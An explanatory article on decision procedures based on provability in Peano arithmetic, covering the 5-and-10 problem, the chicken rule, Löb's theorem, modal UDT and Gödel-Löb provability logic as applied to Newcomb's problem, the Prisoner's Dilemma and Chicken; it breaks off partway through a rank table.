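# Decision procedures based on provability in Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken: what they guarantee and what they do not

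## What is a decision procedure based on provability?

A decision procedure based on provability is a rule for choosing an action by looking for formal proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, that outcome results". The agent that follows the rule has a complete description of itself and its surroundings, and it acts on what it finds. A small group of programmers and mathematicians developed such agents from 2010 on, mostly in posts on the forum LessWrong. The subject draws on mathematical logic and decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well.

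A decision procedure based on provability treats the world and the agent as deterministic mathematical objects, with the description of the agent contained in the description of the world. The agent has both descriptions in full and must reach its decision by reasoning about them. Most decision theory instead leaves the agent out of its model of the world. In causal decision theory, the most common account, an agent considers what each action would cause but treats its own choice as uncaused. LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless decision theory* likens this to dualist theories of free will. It causes little trouble until something in the world depends on how the agent decides, for example because a predictor has studied the agent or an opponent has read its program.

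An agent in these models is a fixed object that will only ever do one thing, so "if I do this" needs a definition. The "if" is the plain conditional of logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. An agent can often prove such a conditional from the description of the world alone, before it has settled what it will do. But a conditional about an action the agent does not take is true whatever outcome follows the "then", and much of the technical work on these agents tries to keep this from misleading them.

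### A choice about chocolate

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, a set of slides, introduces the method with a choice that nobody needs help with. Someone offers the agent chocolate. If it answers yes it gets some, and if it answers no it gets none. Let A be the sentence "the agent answers yes" and U the sentence "the agent gets chocolate". Both are sentences of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, and □φ is the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof in PA. The offer and the agent then take one line each:

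U ↔ A

A ↔ □(A → U)

The second line defines an agent that answers yes exactly when PA proves that answering yes leads to chocolate. The first line implies A → U, so PA proves A → U. So □(A → U) is true, and the agent answers yes and gets the chocolate.

If the offer is reversed so that answering no earns the chocolate, then U ↔ ¬A, while the agent's own formula stays the same. A → U now amounts to "if A, then not A", which is equivalent to ¬A, so the agent answers yes exactly when PA proves that it answers no. If PA had such a proof, the agent would answer yes, PA could verify that it does, and PA would have proved both A and ¬A. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists, and the agent answers no and again gets the chocolate. Slepnev comments that A seems to be trying to make U true.

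Both agents get the chocolate, but for different reasons. The first acts because it finds a proof. The second finds no proof and falls back on its *default action*, the one it takes when no proof settles the choice. Here that action happens to be the right one. In harder problems, it makes a large difference whether an agent gets a good result because it found a proof or because it failed to find one.

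### Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

In **Newcomb's problem**, an agent faces two closed boxes and may take both or only the second. Before the agent chooses, a perfect predictor puts $1,000 in box 1, and puts $1,000,000 in box 2 if it foresees that the agent will take only box 2. Otherwise it leaves box 2 empty. A familiar argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed, and together they hold $1,000 more than box 2 alone. The opposing argument is that agents who take only box 2 leave with $1,000,000, while agents who take both leave with $1,000.

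Slepnev's slides also express the problem as logical sentences. A is true if the agent takes one box, P if the predictor expects it to, and B1 and B2 if the agent gets the contents of box 1 and box 2 respectively. The world is then P ↔ A, B1 ↔ ¬A and B2 ↔ P. The agent's choice enters through both the prediction and the act, which is how agent and predictor interact without a signal passing back in time. The predictor need not be a copy of the agent. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) considers a predictor whose program looks nothing like the agent's but gives the same output. An agent that reasons about outputs can find this link if it can prove that the two programs give the same output, whereas an agent that searched the world for copies of its own code would miss it.

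In the **Prisoner's Dilemma** two players each cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors get 1 each while two cooperators get 2 each. In the version studied here, as in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the players are programs that can read each other's code before they move. If the two are copies, "I cooperate" and "the other cooperates" are either both true or both false, much like A and P in Newcomb's problem. If they are different programs, each player's move may depend on what it works out about the other's. Running the other program to find out doesn't work, because that program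 may be running the first one, and so on without end. Looking for a proof about the other program avoids this regress, since one can prove things about a program without running it.

In **Chicken**, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. The capital letter distinguishes the game from the chicken rule, a clause that makes an agent take any action it can prove it will not take.

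| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, a driver does best to go straight if they can prove that the other will swerve, and to swerve if they can prove that the other will go straight. So a driver can benefit when others can prove that the driver will go straight, as long as they act on the proof. If both drivers aim for this, they crash. Drivers who are copies of each other always make the same move, so neither can get 4. They get 3 each if they swerve and 0 each if they crash.

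### The logic

A *formal proof* is a finite list of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check such a list line by line. The axioms of PA cover zero, the operation S that takes a number to the next, addition, multiplication, and induction. Two of these axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), which give a two-step proof that 1 + 1 = 2: S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)).

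Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can assign a number to each, its *Gödel number*. Statements about proofs thereby become statements about numbers, and PA can express them. That is what □φ does: it states that some number encodes a proof of φ in PA. For instance, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true, and PA proves it by checking the two steps above. Three facts about □ do nearly all the work:

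- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ): from proofs of "if φ then ψ" and of φ one can assemble a proof of ψ.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact carried out inside PA.

PA does not prove □φ → φ for every φ, and most mistakes beginners make about these agents come from assuming that it does.

The *diagonal lemma* makes self-reference legitimate. For any property B that PA can express, there is a sentence G such that PA proves G ↔ B(the Gödel number of G). For example, if B is "has no proof in PA", then G is equivalent to ¬□G, in effect "this sentence has no proof". The counterpart in programming is a quine, a program that can print or inspect its own source code. The chocolate agent needs the lemma because A occurs on both sides of its definition. A sentence that satisfies the definition exists because A occurs on the right-hand side only inside □,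 where it is represented by its Gödel number. If A also occurred outside □, such a sentence might not exist. For example, no consistent theory proves A ↔ ¬A for any sentence A.

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. By *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, PA does not prove ¬□⊥ if it is consistent. Nor does it then prove ¬□φ for any other formula φ, because an inconsistent PA would prove every formula, and so a proof that φ is unprovable would also establish that PA is consistent. For example, the chocolate agent with the reversed offer answers no because PA has no proof of ¬A, but PA cannot prove that there is no such proof, so it cannot prove that the agent answers no. PA often cannot prove that an agent takes its default action for this reason, and two agents that reason about each other in PA may both be unable to prove what happens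 when neither finds a proof.

The theorem with the most direct use in this subject is *Löb's theorem*: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Put differently, PA can vouch for "if φ has a proof, φ is true" only where it can already prove φ. The standard example among these agents is a puzzle that Slepnev (2010), in *AI cooperation in practice*, put to the readers of LessWrong. A program knows its own source code and checks all proofs up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that it returns 1, it returns 1, and if the search fails it returns 0. Which is it? Both answers look stable, since a program that returns 0 found no proof, as it should, and a program that returns 1 found a correct one. Löb's theorem breaks the tie. Let φ be "the program returns 1" and drop the length limit for simplicity. PA proves □φ → φ just from the program's code, so PA proves φ, the proof is there to find,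 and the program returns 1. (With a limit the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length, and a limit that is high enough.)

To prove Löb's theorem, suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), so ψ says roughly "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Applying □ to the left-to-right half and distributing it shows that PA proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). Since PA also proves □ψ → □□ψ, it proves □ψ → □φ, and with the assumption it proves □ψ → φ. PA proves that this is equivalent to ψ, so it proves ψ. It therefore proves □ψ as well, and from □ψ → φ it gets φ. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where φ is ⊥. The assumption □⊥ → ⊥ is then equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction.

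A stronger theory can prove facts about PA that PA cannot. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, which is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, and each further PA+n adds the consistency of the theory before it. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a program that defects against everybody in the Prisoner's Dilemma. PA proves that the program defects, but it does not prove that PA has no proof that the program cooperates, because PA, if consistent, proves no statement of the form ¬□φ. PA+1 does prove this, because PA would be inconsistent if it had both proofs, and the extra axiom rules that out. They call the distinction essential because an agent may need to know what a second agent does when the second agent's proof search fails, and must then search for proofs in PA+1 or higher.

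A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction and *sound* if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger condition. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom □⊥ ("PA is inconsistent") gives a theory that is still consistent, because PA cannot refute the axiom, but unsound, because the axiom is false. In a proof about one of his agents, Slepnev first wrote that a certain mistaken prediction would make the agent's formal system inconsistent, and changed the word to "unsound" when a reader objected. A theory that proves "the agent does not take action 1" when the agent does take it is unsound, but it is inconsistent only if it also proves that the agent takes action 1.

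A related confusion, between what is true and what an agent can prove, ran through the comments on Slepnev's puzzle. In a harder version of the puzzle, two programs each return 1 on finding a proof that both return the same value. One reader argued that the first program can infer from the second's code that the second returns 1 only if the two outputs match. Slepnev replied that the first program cannot infer this. The second program returns 1 when it finds a *proof* that the outputs match, and to conclude that they do match, the first program would have to establish that the second's proof system is sound. The agents cannot take the soundness of PA for granted, as outside observers can.

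### Where the idea came from

When Slepnev published the first general model, he said that it built on an idea of Nesov's, which built on Wei Dai's, which built on Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, advised an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation, wherever in the world that output has effects. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, set out what came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai's agent has preferences about how certain programs run, some of which contain it as a subroutine. It chooses an output by working out how those programs would run if it gave each possible output. Dai counted logical consequences as well as direct ones, so the agent also considers its choice's consequences for a program that calls an equivalent routine instead of the agent itself. He left the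 task of finding these consequences to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and he called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

Proof search filled that gap. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, described a world program that takes no input, calls the agent and returns a payoff. The agent searches proofs up to a maximum length for theorems of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u", picks the theorem with the largest u, and returns the corresponding a. Most of the theorems it finds have false premises, because the agent returns only one value, but the agent makes the premise of the chosen theorem true by acting on it. Nesov named the approach ambient decision theory and, in the wiki entry *Ambient Decision Theory*, describes it as the variant of UDT that replaces the mathematical intuition in Dai's version with first-order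 logic.

Game theorists had studied a similar setting much earlier. According to Barasz and colleagues, Ken Binmore in the 1980s considered players who are Turing machines and exchange their Gödel numbers before the game, and J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Such a program never cooperates with a defector, but it also defects against a copy of itself that differs only in a trivial detail of notation. Agents that look for proofs about behaviour can ignore such differences, which was a large part of their appeal.

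### Ideal agents and the provability oracle

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, objected that the limit on proof length in the 2010 model is arbitrary, because nothing in the decision problem determines it. Removing the limit does not work on an ordinary computer. A program that searches for a proof of φ stops if there is one and otherwise runs forever, so an agent instructed to take a default action if there is no proof would never take it. A better program cannot solve this in general, because no algorithm decides for every φ whether PA proves it.

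The 2011 model therefore gives the agent an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of a certain kind. Slepnev uses a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program ever stops. It can also determine whether a sentence φ is provable, because a program that goes through all proofs and stops only at a proof of φ will stop exactly when φ is provable. Agents that are sentences, like the one in the chocolate example, need no oracle because they compute nothing, and their choice is the truth value of a sentence. According to Slepnev, the two kinds of model are equivalent, and programs that search proofs up to a fixed size are "almost" equivalent to both.

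Nobody can build an agent with an oracle. In the slides, Slepnev asks what the correct decision is when reasoning uses no resources, and leaves aside efficient algorithms and models of human decisions. The motivation is that practical reasoning approximates something, and Slepnev would like to know what. A person studying these agents on paper is better placed than the agents themselves to work out what they do. Their choices depend only on what is provable, and for definitions of this kind a finite table, with one row for each rank 0, 1, 2 and so on, is enough to determine those choices.

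## Why does the agent need a rule against predicting itself?

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The world is a program that calls the agent and returns the payoff U, which is 5 if the agent takes the $5 (A = 5) and 10 if it takes the $10 (A = 10). As in Slepnev's 2010 model, the agent looks for PA proofs of statements of the form A = a → U = u. Once it has one for each action, it takes the action with the larger u. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10 in a few steps from the world's code, and an agent that finds these two proofs takes the $10.

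The agent may find other proofs, however. If PA proves A ≠ 10, then it also proves A = 10 → U = 0, because the premise is provably false. An agent that finds proofs of this statement and of A = 5 → U = 5 compares 0 with 5 and takes the $5. This makes A = 10 false, so both statements it relied on are true. The agent has made no logical mistake, but it gets $5 less than it could have. This is the *5-and-10 problem*. A proof that an action has some consequence is a *spurious proof* if its conclusion holds only because the agent provably does not take that action.

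For an ordinary program, such proofs always exist. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that PA can always prove what such an agent actually decides, since PA can follow a halting computation from beginning to end. If the agent takes the $5, a proof of A ≠ 10 occurs somewhere in the list of all proofs. The most we can ask is that the agent decide before it reaches that proof.

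### How the agent comes to take the $5

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives a derivation that ends with the agent taking the $5. PA proves each line, and the two lines marked with an asterisk depend on the agent knowing the order in which it searches.

1. A = 5 → U = 5. This follows from the world's code.
2. □(A = 5 → U = 5). Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable.
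3. (∗) The agent finds the proof of A = 5 → U = 5.
4. □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10). The agent takes only one note, so a proof that it takes the $5 yields a proof that it does not take the $10.
5. □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0). From A ≠ 10, any conditional with the premise A = 10 follows.
6. (∗) □(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof of A = 10 → U = 0.
7. □(A = 5) → A = 5. An agent that has found payoffs of 5 and 0 takes the $5.
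8. A = 5. This follows from the previous line by Löb's theorem.

PA proves that if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent takes the $5, so this doesn't have to be assumed.

The lines with an asterisk go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds this proof and uses it". That step is not always available, because if it were, the same derivation with the two notes exchanged would show that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. The step for the $10 note requires the agent to know that if A = 10 → U = 0 has a proof, it will find that proof before any proof that gives the $10 a different payoff. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this particular kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

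An agent can also choose a worse action because of where its proofs come from. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post from 2012, action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. A separate program Q gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides by its own means. Let X be the statement "action 1 pays 5, and if the agent does not take action 1, it gets at most 5". Q searches for proofs of X and gives the agent the first one it finds. If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, and X is true because its second half has a false premise. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof of X, takes action 1, and gets 5 instead of 10.

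Q is designed to cause this failure, but the post describes how it could also happen by accident. Suppose the world performs a long computation before paying out the 10. The natural proof that the other action is better must work through that computation, so a spurious proof that ignores it may be much shorter. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same agent may take the right action for a spurious reason.

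The agent could instead try to recognise spurious proofs and ignore them. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested discarding P → Q if the shortest way to prove it is to prove ¬P or Q first. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. A guarantee based on the test would then depend on how the system lists its proofs, and he knew of no general way to reason about that.

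### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy leaves the proofs alone and changes the agent. He worked out the rule in April 2011 in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", and Slepnev's model of that year puts it at the start of the agent's program:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a u such that PA proves A = a → U = u. If there is none for some action, give up.
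3. Take the action with the largest u.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Nesov compares it to the usual proof that no program can predict for every program whether it halts, in which a program runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

If PA is sound, the agent never acts on the rule. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. The rule then makes the agent take the $10, so PA has proved something false, which a sound theory does not do. The same holds for the $5. It does not matter in which order the agent checks its actions, because there is nothing for it to find. (Soundness is more than the argument needs. With two actions, a weaker assumption about consistency is enough.)

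Although the agent never acts on the rule, it changes what PA can prove about the agent. Suppose PA proved A = 10 → U = 0. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the world's code, and the payoff cannot be both 0 and 10, so PA would prove A ≠ 10, which the rule prevents. The only payoff that PA can prove to follow from taking the $10 is therefore 10, and for the same reason the only payoff it can prove to follow from taking the $5 is 5. The agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the $10. Slepnev describes this as optimality relative to a formal system, meaning that if the system proves some action to be optimal, the agent takes it.

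PA cannot prove that the agent never acts on the rule, because doing so would require proving that certain statements have no proof. So the agent cannot predict that it will take the $10, although an outside observer who assumes PA is sound can easily predict it.

### The comparing agent

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, turned Slepnev's program into a formula of PA that needs no oracle. This *comparing agent* has two actions, C and D, and does what the first applicable line prescribes:

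1. If □(A = C), take D.
2. If □(A = D), take C.
3. If there are numbers a > b such that □((A = C → U = a) ∧ (A = D → U = b)), take C.
4. Otherwise, take D.

Lines 1 and 2 are the chicken rule for two actions. C is the *proof action*, which the agent takes if it proves that C has the higher payoff. D is the default action. Slepnev commented that the definition treats the two actions differently. Nisan answered that Slepnev's own agent is more even-handed because it has a third option, giving up. The comparing agent always acts, and it takes D whenever it has no proof in favour of C, so a proof that D has the higher payoff does not affect its decision.

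A reader proposed adding a line that makes the agent take D if D provably pays more. This line would not change what the agent does, and as Nisan pointed out, one would still have to show that the condition for taking C fails. Another reader suggested a weaker condition for taking C, which requires only that there be some number such that C provably pays at least that much and D provably pays at most that much. This lets the agent act when it knows only bounds on the payoffs.

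The choice between the two notes illustrates the asymmetry. If the $10 is the proof action, PA proves the payoffs 10 and 5, line 3 applies, and the agent takes the $10. If the $5 is the proof action, line 3 would need a proof that the $5 pays more. PA proves the true payoffs, so if it also proved different ones, it would prove that the agent does not take one of the notes, which the chicken rule excludes. The search therefore fails, and the agent takes the $10 by default. The agent gets $10 in both cases, but it has a proof in favour of its choice only when the $10 is the proof action.

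### What happens without the rule

Benson-Tilsen asks what an agent without a separate chicken rule does if it knows its own search order. The agent has finitely many actions, and the payoff depends only on which one it takes. The world is *transparent*, meaning that PA proves a payoff for each action. The agent has an oracle for provability, so it can find a proof of any provable statement. If PA proves more than one payoff for an action, the agent's search order determines which one it uses.

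For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first u for which PA proves that the action yields u. When it has stored a payoff for every action, it takes the action with the highest payoff. If several actions tie, it takes the highest-numbered action among those tied.

Benson-Tilsen's main lemma is that the agent stores either the true payoff of an action or the first payoff on the list for that action. Because the world is transparent, the search stops at the true payoff at the latest. If it stops earlier, PA proves two different payoffs for one action, so it also proves that the agent does not take that action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, including the first on the list, so the search must have stopped at that first payoff.

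Suppose actions 1, 2 and 3 pay 5, 10 and 20, the possible payoffs are 0, 5, 10, 20 and 100, and the lists for the three actions start with 5, 10 and 0. The agent then stores 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, because the first payoff on each of their lists is the true one. If PA proves that the agent does not take action 3, the agent stores 0 for action 3 and takes action 2. PA can verify this, so it proves □(A ≠ 3) → A ≠ 3, and by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 3. The agent therefore stores 0 for action 3, takes action 2 and gets 10 instead of the 20 available from action 3.

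The table gives the outcome for this search order and three others. These outcomes are worked out here from the lemma, not taken from the paper.

| First payoff searched for actions 1, 2, 3 | Payoff stored for actions 1, 2, 3 | Action taken | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 20 | 3 | 20 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 5, 10, 20 | 3 | 20 |

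With 100, 0, 0 the agent takes the worst of the three actions. With 0, 0, 0 it takes the best, but only because the best action has the highest number and wins ties. If the numbering were reversed, the agent would get 5 with the same search order. The agent stores the true payoff of every action only with 100, 100, 100. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would store 100 for that action and take an action with 100 stored. PA would then have proved that the action it took pays 100, which no action does.

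In the general theorem, one action *dominates* another if its true payoff and the first payoff on its list are both greater than the first payoff on the other's list. If two numbers are equal, the tie-breaking rule decides which counts as greater. The agent takes the only action that dominates every action with a higher true payoff and isn't dominated by any action with a lower one. In the first row of the table, this is action 2, because 10 is greater than 0, the first payoff on action 3's list.

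By Benson-Tilsen's corollary, an agent that knows only the actions and the possible payoffs can guarantee the best action only if it starts every search at the highest possible payoff, or at a symbol ∞ that counts as higher than any payoff. If some payoff y is higher than the lowest starting point, an action other than the one with that starting point might actually yield y. The agent would then never take the action with the lowest start, however high its payoff. Benson-Tilsen therefore calls playing chicken "the only way to win", since starting at ∞ has the same effect as the chicken rule. A proof that the agent does not take an action would make that action look better than any real payoff.

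The corollary has a small exception that the paper does not mention. For the action that wins every tie, the search can start one step below the highest possible payoff, and the agent will still take a best action. For example, suppose there are two actions and three possible payoffs, 0, 5 and 10, and the search starts at 10 for action 1 and at 5 for action 2, which wins ties. A check of all nine combinations of true payoffs shows that the agent always takes a best action.

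The result covers a narrow class of agents: those that reason only by deduction, get an answer to every question about provability, know the order of their search, and act in a world where PA can prove the payoff of each action. This excludes, for instance, worlds with an opponent whose move depends on a proof search that PA cannot prove will fail. Even for this class, Benson-Tilsen mentions a way around the problem. Since the payoff depends only on the action, the agent could ask what payoff any program taking that action would receive, and would not have to reason about itself. Benson-Tilsen does not use this method because the aim is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, and the logical consequences of their own output matter for such agents.

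### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. Nesov argues that the agent loses very little. It must be unable to prove "I cooperate", but its choice depends only on statements of the form "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", which it may still prove. In the comments to his post, Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given an assumption about one's own decision. Benson-Tilsen takes the corollary as "some small evidence" that an agent which knows all logical consequences of its beliefs cannot avoid the handicap, and therefore as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic.

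It is also unclear whether an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. Benson-Tilsen raises this question but does not answer it.

The rule is also hard to carry over to agents that work with probabilities. Such an agent estimates the payoff of an action by conditioning on taking it. If the agent is certain that it will not take the action, it is conditioning on an event with probability 0, and the estimate is undefined. The closest equivalent of the chicken rule would be to immediately take any action to which the agent assigns probability 0. According to Benson-Tilsen, in one framework for probabilities over logical theories, this may raise the probability of those actions only to an infinitesimal.

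Another option is to act at random now and then. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers this for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time. The agent tries each action with a small probability ε, regardless of its merits, so it always has some experience to condition on. In the 5-and-10 problem, it learns to take the $10 almost every time. But for an agent that makes many decisions, even a rare random action may be disastrous. According to the post, the larger problem is that the agent can take an action either by exploring or by choosing it, and the consequences may differ.

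A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed using the randomness only in proofs, not in the agent. One would assume a tiny chance that the agent has been replaced by a program that acts at random, and see what follows as that chance goes to zero. Slepnev objected that this works only if all copies of the agent are replaced together, which is not very realistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

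Even when the rule works as intended, it blocks only spurious proofs, and an agent can go wrong without one. The post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. If the agent took action 1, PA could verify this and would prove that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. PA would then be inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA can carry out this argument too, so it proves that action 1 pays 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, though a program that simply took action 1 would get 10. The chicken rule does not help, because PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1, which would require proving that some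 statement has no proof.

An agent can avoid the 5-and-10 problem without a separate rule against predicting itself. *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, a later post, describes an agent that collects every function f from actions to payoffs for which PA proves U = f(A). It rates each action by the highest payoff that any of these functions assigns to that action, and takes the action with the best rating. The true function is among those it collects, so the $10 gets a rating of at least 10. To prefer the $5, the agent would need one of these functions to assign the $5 a payoff of 10 or more. It would then take the $5 and receive 5, and PA would have proved something false. The agent must collect all the functions, because the problem returns if it stops at the first one it finds.

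In a 2018 reply to this post, Slepnev wrote that some time after 2011 he and others had found that "the chicken rule isn't needed". They had moved to a version called modal UDT, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is checking. This search starts with the highest payoff for every action, as Benson-Tilsen's corollary requires. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, and the agent would stop its search and act.

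## How can one work out what such an agent will do?

Modal UDT and the chocolate agent are defined by statements about what PA can prove. No algorithm can decide every such statement, but these agents depend only on whether the provability of some sentences follows from the provability of others. A table can determine this, often with only three or four rows.

### Gödel-Löb provability logic

*Gödel-Löb provability logic* (GL) has letters p, q and so on, which stand for whole sentences, and it has ⊥, the usual logical connectives and □. It has no numbers and no expressions such as "for every n". Its axioms are the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and all formulas of these two forms:

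- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ

The second is Löb's theorem, written as a formula. GL also has two rules. One may infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and one may infer □φ from φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that □φ → □□φ follows from these axioms and rules, so GL doesn't need it as an axiom.

To translate a formula of GL into arithmetic, one replaces each letter with a sentence of PA and reads □ as "PA proves". *Solovay's theorem*, which Robert Solovay published in 1976, states that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves all its translations. For example, GL does not prove □p → p. PA proves the translation in which p is 1 + 1 = 2, but not the one in which p is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. A formula without letters has only one translation, so GL proves the formula exactly when PA proves that translation.

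Half of the theorem is easy, since PA satisfies the axioms and rules of GL. The harder half is that GL proves every general law about provability that PA proves and that can be written with only □ and the connectives. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, describe a proof of Solovay's theorem that the proof assistant Lean 4 can check line by line. They first completed it in April 2025 and know of no earlier computer-checked proof of the theorem.

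Unlike provability in PA, provability in GL is *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can determine for every formula whether GL proves it. If GL does not prove a formula, there is a finite counterexample whose maximum size depends on the formula's length, so a program can check all candidates and stop. This works because GL treats the sentences of arithmetic as unanalysed blocks. Another article titled *Provability logic* points out that adding quantifiers would make the logic undecidable again. Even without quantifiers, long formulas can be hard to decide because the problem is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only moderately with the length of the formula, but as far as anyone knows, the time may grow exponentially.

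### Definitions that refer to themselves

A formula φ(p) is *modalized* in p if every occurrence of p is inside some □. The *fixed-point theorem*, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, concerns such formulas. If φ(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula ψ that does not contain p and for which

GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ),

where ⊢ means "proves". The formula ψ is a *fixed point* of φ. It solves the definition p ↔ φ(p) without referring to itself.

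By the *uniqueness theorem*, there is only one solution up to provable equivalence. If GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ) and GL ⊢ χ ↔ φ(χ), then GL ⊢ ψ ↔ χ. Barasz and colleagues derive the version that matters for agents, in which the solutions may be any sentences of arithmetic. If PA proves both α ↔ φ(α) and β ↔ φ(β), then it proves α ↔ β. Two programs that provably satisfy the same definition therefore take the same action, even if they are written in different languages and refer to themselves in different ways. Benja Fallenstein notes in *A primer on provability logic* that both theorems also hold for several definitions that refer to one another. One can therefore solve for an agent, its world and its opponents together.

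The □ is essential because without it the definitions may not determine what the players do. Suppose two players each cooperate exactly when the other does. Then A ↔ B and B ↔ A, which is true if both cooperate and also if both defect. In an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, strategies depend directly on the opponent's output in this way, and Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several fixed points, or none. If each player instead cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other does, the definitions become A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, which have only one solution.

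One can solve a definition of the form p ↔ □D(p) by replacing p inside the □ with a true sentence, ⊤. For the chocolate agent, A ↔ □(A → U), if U does not depend on what the agent does, the solution is □(⊤ → U), which simplifies to □U. To check this, one substitutes □U for A in the definition, which then requires □U ↔ □(□U → U). The right-to-left half is Löb's theorem, and the left-to-right half holds because a proof of U also proves □U → U. So this agent answers yes exactly when PA proves that it will get chocolate. If U depends on A, one has to solve both definitions together, which is usually easier with a table.

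### The rank table

The table comes from a possible-worlds interpretation of GL. A model is a finite tree of worlds, and □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every world further along the branches from there. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly those formulas that hold at every world of every such tree. Whether a formula without letters holds at a world depends only on the world's *rank*, the length of the longest path that leads on from it. A single list of ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on can therefore replace all the trees for these formulas, and □φ holds at a rank if φ holds at all lower ranks.

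Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an article in an online encyclopedia of mathematics, uses this to solve self-referential definitions. The procedure is:

1. Write down the definitions, making sure that every self-reference is inside a □.
2. At rank 0, mark every statement that begins with □ as true, because there are no lower ranks at which it could fail. Use the definitions to work out everything else at that rank.
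3. At the next rank, mark □φ as true if φ was true at all lower ranks, and otherwise as false. Work out everything else again.
4. Repeat step 3 until two successive rows agree on every □ statement, including those inside other □ statements. All later rows will be the same.

This procedure illustrates the uniqueness theorem, since it never leaves a choice about what to write. It also has to end, because once φ has failed at some rank, □φ is false at every higher rank. Each □ statement can therefore change at most once, from true to false, and with k such statements the values settle by rank k.

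The simplest table is the one for repeated boxes. □ⁿ⊥ stands for ⊥ with n boxes in front of it.

| Rank | □⊥ | □²⊥ | □³⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
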